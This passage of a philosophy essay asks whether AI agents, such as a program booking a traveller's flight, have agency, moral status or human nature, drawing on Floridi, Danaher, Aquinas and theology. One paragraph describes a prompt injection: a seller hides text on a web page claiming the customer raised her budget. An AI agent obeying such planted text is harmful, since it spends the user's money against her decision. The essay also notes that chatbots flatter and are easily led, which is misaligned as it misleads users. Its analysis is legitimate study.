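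Floridi and Sanders treat morality in the same way. An agent is good if all its actions respect a threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. If the threshold is Ana's limit of 300 pounds per payment, her program is good unless it makes a larger payment. The program doesn't need free will or feelings to be good or evil in this sense, and the same approach lets animals and organisations count as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality". It is useful for checking software, but the table program could be just as good by this standard.

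Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use the method to argue against its inventors. They compare the user's level with the designer's, and imagine artificial agents that run on tables. At the designer's level, a program that can't modify its table is plainly different from a human being. They conclude that it is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if a program could rewrite its whole table, they think its designer would keep a strong moral responsibility. That may well be true, but a hospital is also responsible for what its surgeons do, and they are still moral agents, so the designer's responsibility doesn't show that the program isn't one.

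Choosing the user's level makes agency depend on how little the user knows. If Ana learned to program, her assistant would stop being an agent for her. Floridi and Sanders could fairly reply that human agency also disappears at some levels. A scientist who records only the firing of individual cells in Ana's brain will not find her choosing a flight, but nobody concludes that she doesn't choose. We therefore need a reason to prefer one level, and a sensible one is that it explains why the thing did what it did. An engineer who describes the planning program in terms of options and their value has explained the booking, whereas explaining the table program's booking requires referring to the clerks.

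Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers (2014), in *Artefacts, Agency, and Action Schemes*, ask what anyone gains by calling artifacts agents. They explain the unintended effects that impressed Verbeek with what they call an action scheme, the set of actions open to a person in a situation, each more or less attractive to her. Energy-saving bulbs, for instance, were supposed to cut electricity use, but they also made it cheaper to leave the lights on, so people left them on for longer. We can understand how the bulbs made this option more attractive without treating them as agents. Peterson and Spahn (2011) pointed out in a reply to Illies and Meijers that natural events can change people's options just as unpredictably.

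Illies and Meijers also think that a thin definition of agency discards a useful concept. Many philosophers expect a moral agent to understand the options in a situation and to be able to act for good moral reasons. If a man shoots someone, we don't hold the pistol responsible. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, since we could use "agent" in a thin sense for programs and a rich sense for people. But Illies and Meijers are right that calling something an agent should help to explain what it does.

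Calling a light bulb an agent explains nothing about it. Calling the planning program an agent explains more, because the program rejected the cheaper flight on the basis of what it represents and compares. An action scheme doesn't explain that rejection, because it describes Ana's options, and she was asleep. Illies and Meijers acknowledge in a note that some high-tech artifacts are becoming more like agents, and they leave open whether people will one day need to call them agents. Their argument is therefore good against agency in bulbs and speed bumps, but it doesn't rule out agency in software.

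### Danaher's argument from behaviour to moral status

Moral status is another thing that people have tried to derive from behaviour. To have it is to matter morally for one's own sake, as a dog does and a dog lead doesn't. John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), argues as follows:

1. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way as something that we agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status.
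2. Robots can come to behave in roughly the same way as such things.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher treats behaviour as evidence of a mind, but he doesn't claim that a mind consists of behaviour. Nobody can observe a friend's or a dog's pain directly, so in practice we go by how they act. He thinks that if this evidence is good enough for the dog, it should be good enough for a robot that acts like one.

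Even if Danaher is right, his conclusion is about moral status, which doesn't require much agency. A newborn baby matters a great deal even though it can do very little. The argument also has trouble with behaviour that comes from a table. Suppose the clerks added a row that made Ana's program beg for mercy whenever she tried to delete it. Hardly anyone who had seen the table would think she now owed the program something. Danaher could reasonably reply that the inner workings are observable too and should count as part of the performance, but his argument would then rest on functional organisation as well as outward behaviour.

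Language models add a further difficulty because, as Barandiaran and Almendros point out, training on human writing has already given them a human shape. People who can suffer have written many descriptions of suffering, so a model that has learned to continue their texts will produce convincing complaints whether or not anything hurts it. Block's Martians, like dogs that yelp, did not learn to complain from human writing, which is one reason their complaints would be better evidence than a chatbot's. Still, Danaher is right that it would be unfair to demand from machines a kind of proof that nobody could supply for a friend.

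### Agents that keep themselves going

A sceptic may feel that all this misses the main difference, which is that Ana is alive. But "it isn't alive" is no more of an argument than "it's made of silicon" until someone explains what life has to do with acting. Barandiaran and Almendros try to explain it. They start from the common idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, and they derive three conditions, which even a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets:

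- Individuality: an agent produces or sustains itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium makes its own membrane and the chemicals inside it.
- Normativity: because it could fall apart, some things are good or bad for it. Sugar keeps the bacterium going, while a poison breaks it down.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its behaviour. The bacterium swims towards the sugar instead of drifting there.

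Hospital care illustrates the last condition, since a nurse's actions serve the patient's goals but aren't the patient's own actions.

Barandiaran and Almendros add that habits can play the role in human beings that metabolism plays in a bacterium. A philosopher's norms, for example, come from an identity that she sustains by acting on it. She struggles to get a sentence right because she sees herself as a philosopher, and that struggle helps to keep her one.

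Language models do badly by these standards. People build them and keep them running, so they don't sustain themselves. Their training uses a measure of error that engineers chose, and nothing is good or bad for the model itself. A model sits idle until a prompt arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros call it a "library-that-talks". They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

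Developers turn such a model into a so-called agent by adding memory, planning, a routine for checking its own work, tools such as a web browser, and sometimes other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make the system more of a source of its own actions, because it can rewrite the instructions it will later follow, but they don't think the additions give it norms of its own.

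Barandiaran and Almendros wrote in 2024 that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. That evidence is now out of date, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often catch their own errors without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros could still say that such a model corrects itself by a standard its developers supplied. But people also get many of their standards from parents and teachers, so the origin of a standard can't be the whole difference. On their theory, the important difference is whether the standard helps to sustain whoever follows it.

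That requirement is open to challenge. A hunger striker risks her life for a cause, which is hard to explain with a theory built on metabolism alone. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that she is sustaining her identity as a protester. But if sustaining an identity is enough, it isn't obvious that only living things could do it. An artifact might build up habits and depend on keeping them. Dennett's imaginary robot, which has to find its own power for four centuries, comes much closer to this than a program whose electricity somebody else supplies. So on their theory Ana's program is not an agent, because it has nothing of its own to keep going, but a future artifact might have.

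### How a current AI agent measures up

Suppose Ana's program is of a type now on sale, a language model with a memory, a browser and permission to make payments. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) illustrates three levels of such systems with an email assistant. At the lowest level, it talks like an executive assistant but remembers nothing beyond the current prompt. At the second, it learns the user's preferences and drafts some replies. At the highest, it watches the inbox, resolves calendar conflicts and follows up without waiting for a prompt. Ana's program would reach that level if her flight were cancelled and it rebooked her before she woke up.

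Ana's program clearly meets Floridi and Sanders's first criterion, interactivity. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out levels of autonomy, from performing a single automated task to performing every task without oversight, and reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. It also separates autonomy from capability. Ana's program could be better than any travel agent at finding fares and still have to ask her before each payment. But for autonomy, Floridi and Sanders require only that a system can change its state without a stimulus, and a program that checks fares every ten minutes seems to do that, as does an alarm clock.

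Adaptability is harder to judge. The language model may not change between jobs, but the program adds to its notes, and the notes affect what it does next. The program is adaptable if the notes count as part of its rules, but not if they count as information that the rules operate on. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adds a fourth condition, normativity, and treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It also says that such systems generally resemble human behaviour without inherently possessing agency. A high degree of agenticness therefore evidently doesn't settle the sceptic's question of whether a system has agency.

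*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) makes the bolder claim that language model agents have agency but lack intelligence. One of its conditions for agency is choice, written H(A|S) > 0, which means that knowing the situation S still leaves some uncertainty about the action A. Language models meet this condition because the software normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, with a setting called the temperature controlling how random the pick is. The theory also requires that a system's responses affect what happens to it later, as a model's replies do in a conversation. Intelligence, under this theory, requires a system to monitor how well it is dealing with its surroundings and reorganise itself when things go badly, which these agents don't do.

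This is an odd standard for choice. If Ana turned the temperature down to zero, her program would no longer have a choice by this standard, though it might compare the flights just as carefully. Yet Block's machine, which has the intelligence of a toaster, seems to meet the standard quite well, because it picks at random among its listed conversations and its replies influence what the judge types next.

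*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions that Ana can use to learn more about her program: how rigidly it keeps its preferences from one task to another, how far it can proceed without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal when something goes wrong. If the airline's payment page crashes, a persistent program tries again later or finds another seller at the same price. If the program favours early departures for every customer, whether or not they mentioned the time, it has brought a preference to the job that didn't come from Ana. These are still facts about behaviour, which a big enough table could imitate. But a program that gets round many unanticipated obstacles is probably representing its goal in some way.

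Even so, people still choose most of the goals, as Chai and Railton observe in the 2026 update of their paper, whereas humans and other animals can revise even their final goals. The program can decide to go through Zurich, but it can't decide that Ana would be happier at home. On their account, it therefore has a lower profile of agency than she does, but it still has some agency.

The position paper *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) points to another difference. A language model receives everything as text, including its instructions, the state of the world and the results of its actions, so ambiguous or hostile wording can change how it interprets its situation. A dishonest seller might hide a sentence on a web page saying that the customer has raised her budget to 900 pounds. A false notice can fool Ana as well, but she is unlikely to mistake a line on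 a seller's website for her own decision. If the program can't reliably tell the seller's text from Ana's decisions, that is a better reason to doubt how firmly it holds her goal than the fact that it runs on a computer.

### How easily people see minds

People don't usually apply criteria like these before they decide that something has a mind. In an experiment published in 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short animated film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with an opening like a door. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living things, mostly people, and many told a connected story, typically of a bully chasing a couple.

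Computers have had a similar effect for decades. Block recalls a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so a remark about one's father brought up a stock question about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Technical training doesn't seem to prevent this response. Illies and Meijers cite a study in which 83 per cent of computer science students attributed some aspect of agency to computers, such as making decisions or having intentions.

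In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had 300 American adults rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100. About two-thirds gave it more than the lowest score, and those who used it more often tended to rate it higher. The study doesn't show whether using ChatGPT makes people see a mind in it, or whether people who see a mind in it enjoy using it more. The participants also rated experience, not agency, though people who attribute one to a chatbot may readily attribute the other.

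Because people see intentions even in a triangle, the fact that they see them in Ana's program is poor evidence that the program has any. A polite manner or a human first name may be influencing them, much as the smiling figure on the roasting spit influenced Latour when he was a child. But an impression that comes too easily can still be correct. Heider and Simmel's students would have been right to see a bully if the film had shown real people from above.

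## Whether doing human work could give an artifact human nature

Ana's cat has agency too, so even proof that her program had agency of its own would not show that it shares her human nature. Showing that requires a principle connecting what a thing does with what it is. Aristotle held that a thing's function makes it the kind of thing it is. The scholastics, the medieval university philosophers who built on him, held that action follows from being, and that we can therefore discover a thing's nature by watching what it does.

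A less technical version of the idea is that work made us human in the first place. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, argued in an 1876 essay that labour had created the human being. In his account, apes' hands became free for work, and their descendants slowly acquired better hands, then speech and larger brains. Even if he was right, he was describing how bodies changed over many generations, which gives no reason to think that a machine becomes human by taking over a task that humans already do.

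### Function as what fixes a kind

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says that an eye that has lost its sight is an eye in name only, like an eye in a statue or a painting. He says the same of tools in the *Meteorology*, where a wooden saw is no more a saw than one in a picture. If a thing belongs to its kind because of what it can do, then a substitute that can do the same may belong to that kind too. If surgeons gave a blind man a camera that sent signals along his optic nerve, and he could read a newspaper with it, it would seem natural to call the camera his eye. By the same reasoning, a machine that could perform the human function would be human.

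Doing a human task, such as booking flights, isn't the same as performing the human function. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether a human being has a function beyond those of carpenters and tanners, or of eyes, hands and feet. He sets aside nourishment and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. That leaves an active life guided by reason, and it has to be a complete life, because a short time isn't enough. He spends much of the book on what such a life involves, including anger, money, friendship and pleasure.

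On Aristotle's principle, a machine that took over all of a travel agent's work might count as a travel agent, just as anything that saws might count as a saw. But a travel agent's job isn't what makes her human, and she will still be human after she retires. Until the middle of the twentieth century, for example, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations, perhaps for an observatory or an army. Machines took over the work and the job title without becoming human.

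Doing many jobs for people wouldn't add up to living a human life, because people can't hand over every part of their lives. A program can order Ana's dinner but can't eat it for her, and nobody can sleep, grow up or fall in love on her behalf. This is a problem for a defender who answers that one job is too few, and that a machine might perform the human function if it booked flights, taught children, comforted the sick and governed a city. A robot that lived a whole life of its own, guided by reason, would have a better claim under Aristotle's principle, whether or not it ever did anything for us.

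The principle also has to allow for sleeping people and babies. Aristotle can say that a closed eye is still an eye because it has the power to see, and that a baby is already developing an adult's powers. But then a thing's powers determine its kind, and its work is at most evidence of those powers.

### Action follows from being

Under the scholastic rule *agere sequitur esse*, a thing acts according to what it is. Fire, for example, heats because it is hot. Since nobody can observe a nature directly, the scholastics inferred it from what things do, much as a chemist does. If a lump of metal fizzes in water and burns with a lilac flame, the chemist concludes that it is potassium. She needs to see the flame because sodium fizzes in water too.

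An operation reveals a thing's nature only if the thing performs it by its own power and nothing of another nature could perform it. Hot water can warm a person's hands, but its heat came from a flame, so this doesn't show that water is hot by nature. Similarly, the axe in Aquinas's example helps to make a couch without having the skill to make one.

Even things that act by their own power can get the same result in different ways. Marx writes in *Capital* that a bee's honeycomb would put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he first builds the structure in his imagination. Likewise, the seat through Zurich would be the same whether Ana, Marta or the program booked it.

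Aquinas believed that angels grasp truths all at once, while human beings reach the same truths by reasoning from one thing to another. Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents*, quotes Aquinas's discussion as a model for comparing people with AI. Aquinas says there that the angels' power of knowing belongs to the same genus as human reason and is only more perfect, yet angels aren't human. Likewise, Ana's program could reason its way to Zurich as she would have and still not share her nature.

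Haselager doubts that AI gets even that far. In 2020 he told a chatbot called Kuki that he had lost control over his fingers, and it suggested looking for them on a hand. He takes such mistakes to show that language models process words without understanding anything. Current models rarely make mistakes that crude, as Haselager expected, but he says that fewer mistakes won't change how the models work. If fewer mistakes can't count against his view, though, he needs evidence about how they work, and that evidence is mixed, as the Othello-GPT experiments showed.

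### God's deputies and ours

The first chapter of Genesis says that God made human beings in his own image, but it doesn't explain what that means. *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Dorobantu, 2022) describes how theologians have interpreted it. For many centuries, most took the image to be a special capacity, usually reason. This substantive reading lost support after Darwin, as scientists found more and more of our mental capacities, at least in part, in other animals. Many theologians now prefer a functional reading, in which humans bear God's image by acting as his deputies on earth. In the ancient Near East, people called a king or pharaoh the image of a god because he exercised authority on that god's behalf.

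This reading seems to offer artifacts what they need, because it makes the image depend on acting for someone:

1. Human beings bear God's image because he has appointed them to act for him.
2. If acting as someone's deputy is enough to bear that person's image, it should also be enough when the person is human.
3. People appoint machines to act for them.
4. So those machines bear the image of people.

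A critic could reject the second step on the ground that God's appointments may have effects that ours lack. But if the argument works, then a shepherd who sends his dog to bring in the flock has also appointed a deputy, and the dog bears his image. That conclusion is odd but harmless, because bearing the shepherd's image does not make the dog human. Theologians who read Genesis in this way also do not conclude that human beings are divine. If machines stand to us as we stand to God, then by the same reasoning machines are not human, which the analogy's defenders may not want to accept.

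Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist, noticed that AI researchers had pursued likenesses corresponding to all the main readings of Genesis. In *In Our Image* (2002) she compared the two debates, and Jiménez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument, Imago Dei or Figura Hominis*, summarises her scheme:

| Reading | How humans bear God's image | How a machine might bear ours |
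| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantive | By what they are, especially rational | By working in a way analogous to the human mind |
| Functional | By what they do as God's representatives | By performing tasks that people typically perform |
| Relational | By their encounters with God and one another | By relating to people and learning from its surroundings |

Work is central only to the functional reading. On the substantive reading, Ana's program would need a mind something like hers, whatever it used that mind for. On the relational reading, it would need a relationship with her, but she may not think about the program again until her next trip.

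According to Jiménez-Rodríguez, Herzfeld did not at first say that AI could be in the image of God, but in a later article she proposed widening the idea to include other members of a "cognitive family". She reasoned that humans share in aspects of divinity and pass on some human qualities when they create AI in their own image. We may well receive some qualities from God and pass some on to machines, but these need not be the same qualities. A woman may inherit her grandmother's laugh, for example, and a portrait of her may capture the shape of her nose without having the laugh.

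### Dorobantu's objections

Dorobantu thinks a capable enough machine would be a problem for the functional reading of the image of God. Humans have made farm animals suffer on an enormous scale and are heating the atmosphere, so an artificial superintelligence might look after the earth better than we do. If the image consists in governing well, perhaps the machine would have a better claim to it.

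His answer comes from the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who thought that humans have a priestly vocation to raise the world up to God. Managing the world efficiently would not fulfil that vocation, which belongs to a relationship of love between God and human beings. Someone who doesn't believe in God can't test this, but part of the argument holds without the theology. A usurper may govern a province better than the viceroy did and still not be the king's representative, because the king didn't appoint him. This point helps protect our position as God's deputies, but it doesn't count against a machine made in our image, because Ana did appoint her program.

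On the relational reading, Dorobantu's main objection is that machines are not vulnerable. He argues that people form deep relationships because they are mortal, need one another and can get hurt. A machine with backup copies would be almost immortal, and one that coldly calculated the best outcome would never do anything as risky as falling in love.

Dorobantu's 2022 point about cold calculation has held up poorly, because chatbots trained on human text have turned out to be effusive, flattering and easily led. Backups may also offer less protection than he supposes, since a company can delete those too. But he is right that needing other people is a large part of human life, and that a machine could match us at many tasks while having quite different needs. He points out that people and programs already label the same images and play the same board games by very different methods. He also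 admits that nobody knows what makes us conscious selves, and thinks it unwise to declare that machines will never become selves. He expects that if one did, its inner life would probably be very unlike ours.

### The king's son and the king's coin

In his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that a king's image can exist in something of the same nature, such as his son, or in something of a different nature, such as his coin. He thought that Christ is the image of God as a son is the image of his father, and that other human beings are images of God as a coin is the image of a king.

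A coin is a useful comparison for artifacts because it looks like the king and, in a way, stands in for him, since merchants accept it on his authority. But it is still made of silver. The king's son may look nothing like his father and have no authority. He is human because he has human parents, not because he resembles the king or stands in for him.

C. S. Lewis made a similar point in *Mere Christianity* (1952). He wrote that people beget babies of the same kind as themselves, but what they make is of a different kind. A clever enough sculptor can make a statue that looks very like a man but isn't one. Lewis's rule may not hold forever. If engineers assembled a living human body cell by cell, and it felt hunger, learned to talk and had children, it would be hard to deny that it was human merely because somebody had made it. Even then, its work would not be what made it human, because it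 would have been human before it was given any.

People who think that relationships make us human may find all this too biological. Suppose a household robot has looked after a family for 30 years, and they have come to think of it as one of them. If belonging to a human community makes something human, then perhaps the robot has earned its place by its work. But on that account the family's acceptance makes it human, and they could have refused it, or accepted a robot that had never done any work. A theory that lets a community admit a machine to humanity would also let the community expel a person, as slave owners tried to do.

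### Jiménez-Rodríguez's figure of the human

Jiménez-Rodríguez thinks AI is more than an instrument but less than an image of God. He compares seven ideas theologians have connected with the image of God (intelligence, free agency, consciousness, embodiment, relationship, creativity and becoming) with what AI researchers mean by similar words. In each case he finds what he calls a semantic reduction. For theologians, creativity involves intention and the pursuit of values such as beauty, but AI researchers mainly mean producing something new and unexpected. People deliberate by weighing facts, values and moral norms within a personal history, while an AI decision is the output of a process that optimises some function, such as the length of a journey.

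This comparison shows that people use the same words in different senses, which is a good reason not to infer from the word "decision" that a system decides as humans do. It is weaker evidence about the systems themselves. If a neuroscientist defined a decision as the moment when activity in some group of brain cells crosses a threshold, that would also be a semantic reduction, but the people she studied would still deliberate. To find out what Ana's program does, we have to examine the program as well as the textbook.

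Jiménez-Rodríguez nevertheless denies that AI is a mere tool, because it solves problems, suggests alternatives to people making decisions, and produces unexpected results. He calls it a *figura hominis*, a figure of the human. He takes the idea from the philosopher Xavier Zubiri, for whom a figure shows something of another reality and depends on that reality for its structure. AI is a figure of the human because people design it, choose its data and set up its learning process. He prefers "figure" to "image" because Christians have long used "image" for our relation to God, and because he holds that only God can create in his own image.

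The proposal rightly allows that something can be more than a tool without being a person. But the human likeness it describes comes from the makers. The engineers who built Ana's program gave it whatever human features it has before she had heard of it, and it would resemble a human just as much if nobody had ever bought a copy.

Jiménez-Rodríguez also adapts a teaching of the Fourth Lateran Council of 1215, that any similarity between creator and creature implies a greater dissimilarity, and applies it to humans and AI. The council was comparing finite creatures with an infinite God, so the differences would always be greater than the similarities. People and programs are both finite, so their differences need not outweigh their similarities. Jiménez-Rodríguez may be right that the differences are greater, but he has to establish this by comparing people and programs.

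### The Vatican on work and human worth

In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues described the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments, objects that this approach judges intelligence only by whether a machine responds suitably, "regardless of how those responses are generated". It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, emotions and relationships with others. The note concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that we should regard it as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

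Like Block's table of conversations, this is a sound objection to the definition, but it doesn't show that no machine thinks. The Vatican is more convincing about what a human life contains when it mentions how much people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. A system that has never had a body or a childhood lacks much of human life, whether or not it can think.

The Vatican also warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as nearly equivalent encourages people to value one another for the work they can do. It says that an unborn child, an unconscious person, and an old person who is suffering all keep their full dignity. Even readers who disagree about some of these cases can accept that an accountant in a coma is still human.

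Oxen took over the pulling of ploughs from people thousands of years ago and have done that work for them ever since, often alongside them, without becoming human. This is better evidence against the idea that machines could become human through work than the example of a comatose accountant, who remains human without working. That example shows only that people don't have to work in order to be human. Work could still be a way for other things to become human, just as taking an oath of citizenship is part of how some people become British, even though most British citizens never took one.

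Pope Leo XIV has since published a more authoritative document, an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests that he sees AI partly as a question about labour. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII argued that a farmer leaves the imprint of his personality on the land he cultivates, and he used this to defend private property. If he was right, work can leave a human mark on a field without giving the field human nature.

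### Likeness through training on human writing

A secular argument for likeness is that language models may take after us because they learn from human writing. In *Non-Human Agents*, Rufiner, Funes and colleagues quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls today's most advanced AI systems "immense mirrors of human intelligence". She thinks they reflect our recorded thoughts and desires, and warns that we may mistake the reflection for a companion.

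Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, takes a warmer view. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it says it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts, given the role of human text in its training. It adds that the record of human civilisation has shaped Claude deeply, and that Claude need not feel like an outsider. But it also describes Claude as a new kind of entity, which should not assume that its existence is like a human's. Anthropic trains Claude on this document, so if Claude describes itself in the same terms, that isn't independent evidence that they are accurate.

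Anthropic attributes Claude's likeness to humans to the writing Claude was trained on, not to its job, so Claude would have that likeness even if no customer ever gave it a task. Anthropic does compare the job with an employee's, but acknowledges that Claude isn't paid and can't resign as a person can.

Two programs that played the board game Go help separate the effect of training from the effect of work. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, had learned partly from records of games between people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself and, as Haselager notes, beat the earlier program by 100 games to 0. Both did the same work for the same company, but only AlphaGo had learned from human players, so if either came to resemble us through its training, it was AlphaGo.

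The task can produce some likeness too. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several opening sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, because they are good moves. Similarly, a program trained only on fares and connections might learn to avoid nine-hour layovers. Service can also affect training if the company that sells Ana's program trains the next version on her conversations, since that version may pick up some of her habits. But it would pick them up just as well from Ana's chats with her sister, which involve no service.

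Vallor's comparison of AI to a mirror is a good warning against seeing a friend in a chatbot, though it understates what a model can do. A mirror shows only what is in front of it, whereas a model can answer a question that nobody has asked before. It learned to do this from people, but learning from people isn't the same as having their nature. If human nature is whatever in us does not come from culture or training, then what a program learns from our books can't be part of it. If human nature is a capacity such as reasoning, training might conceivably produce it, but the program would then have it whether or not Ana ever asked for a flight.
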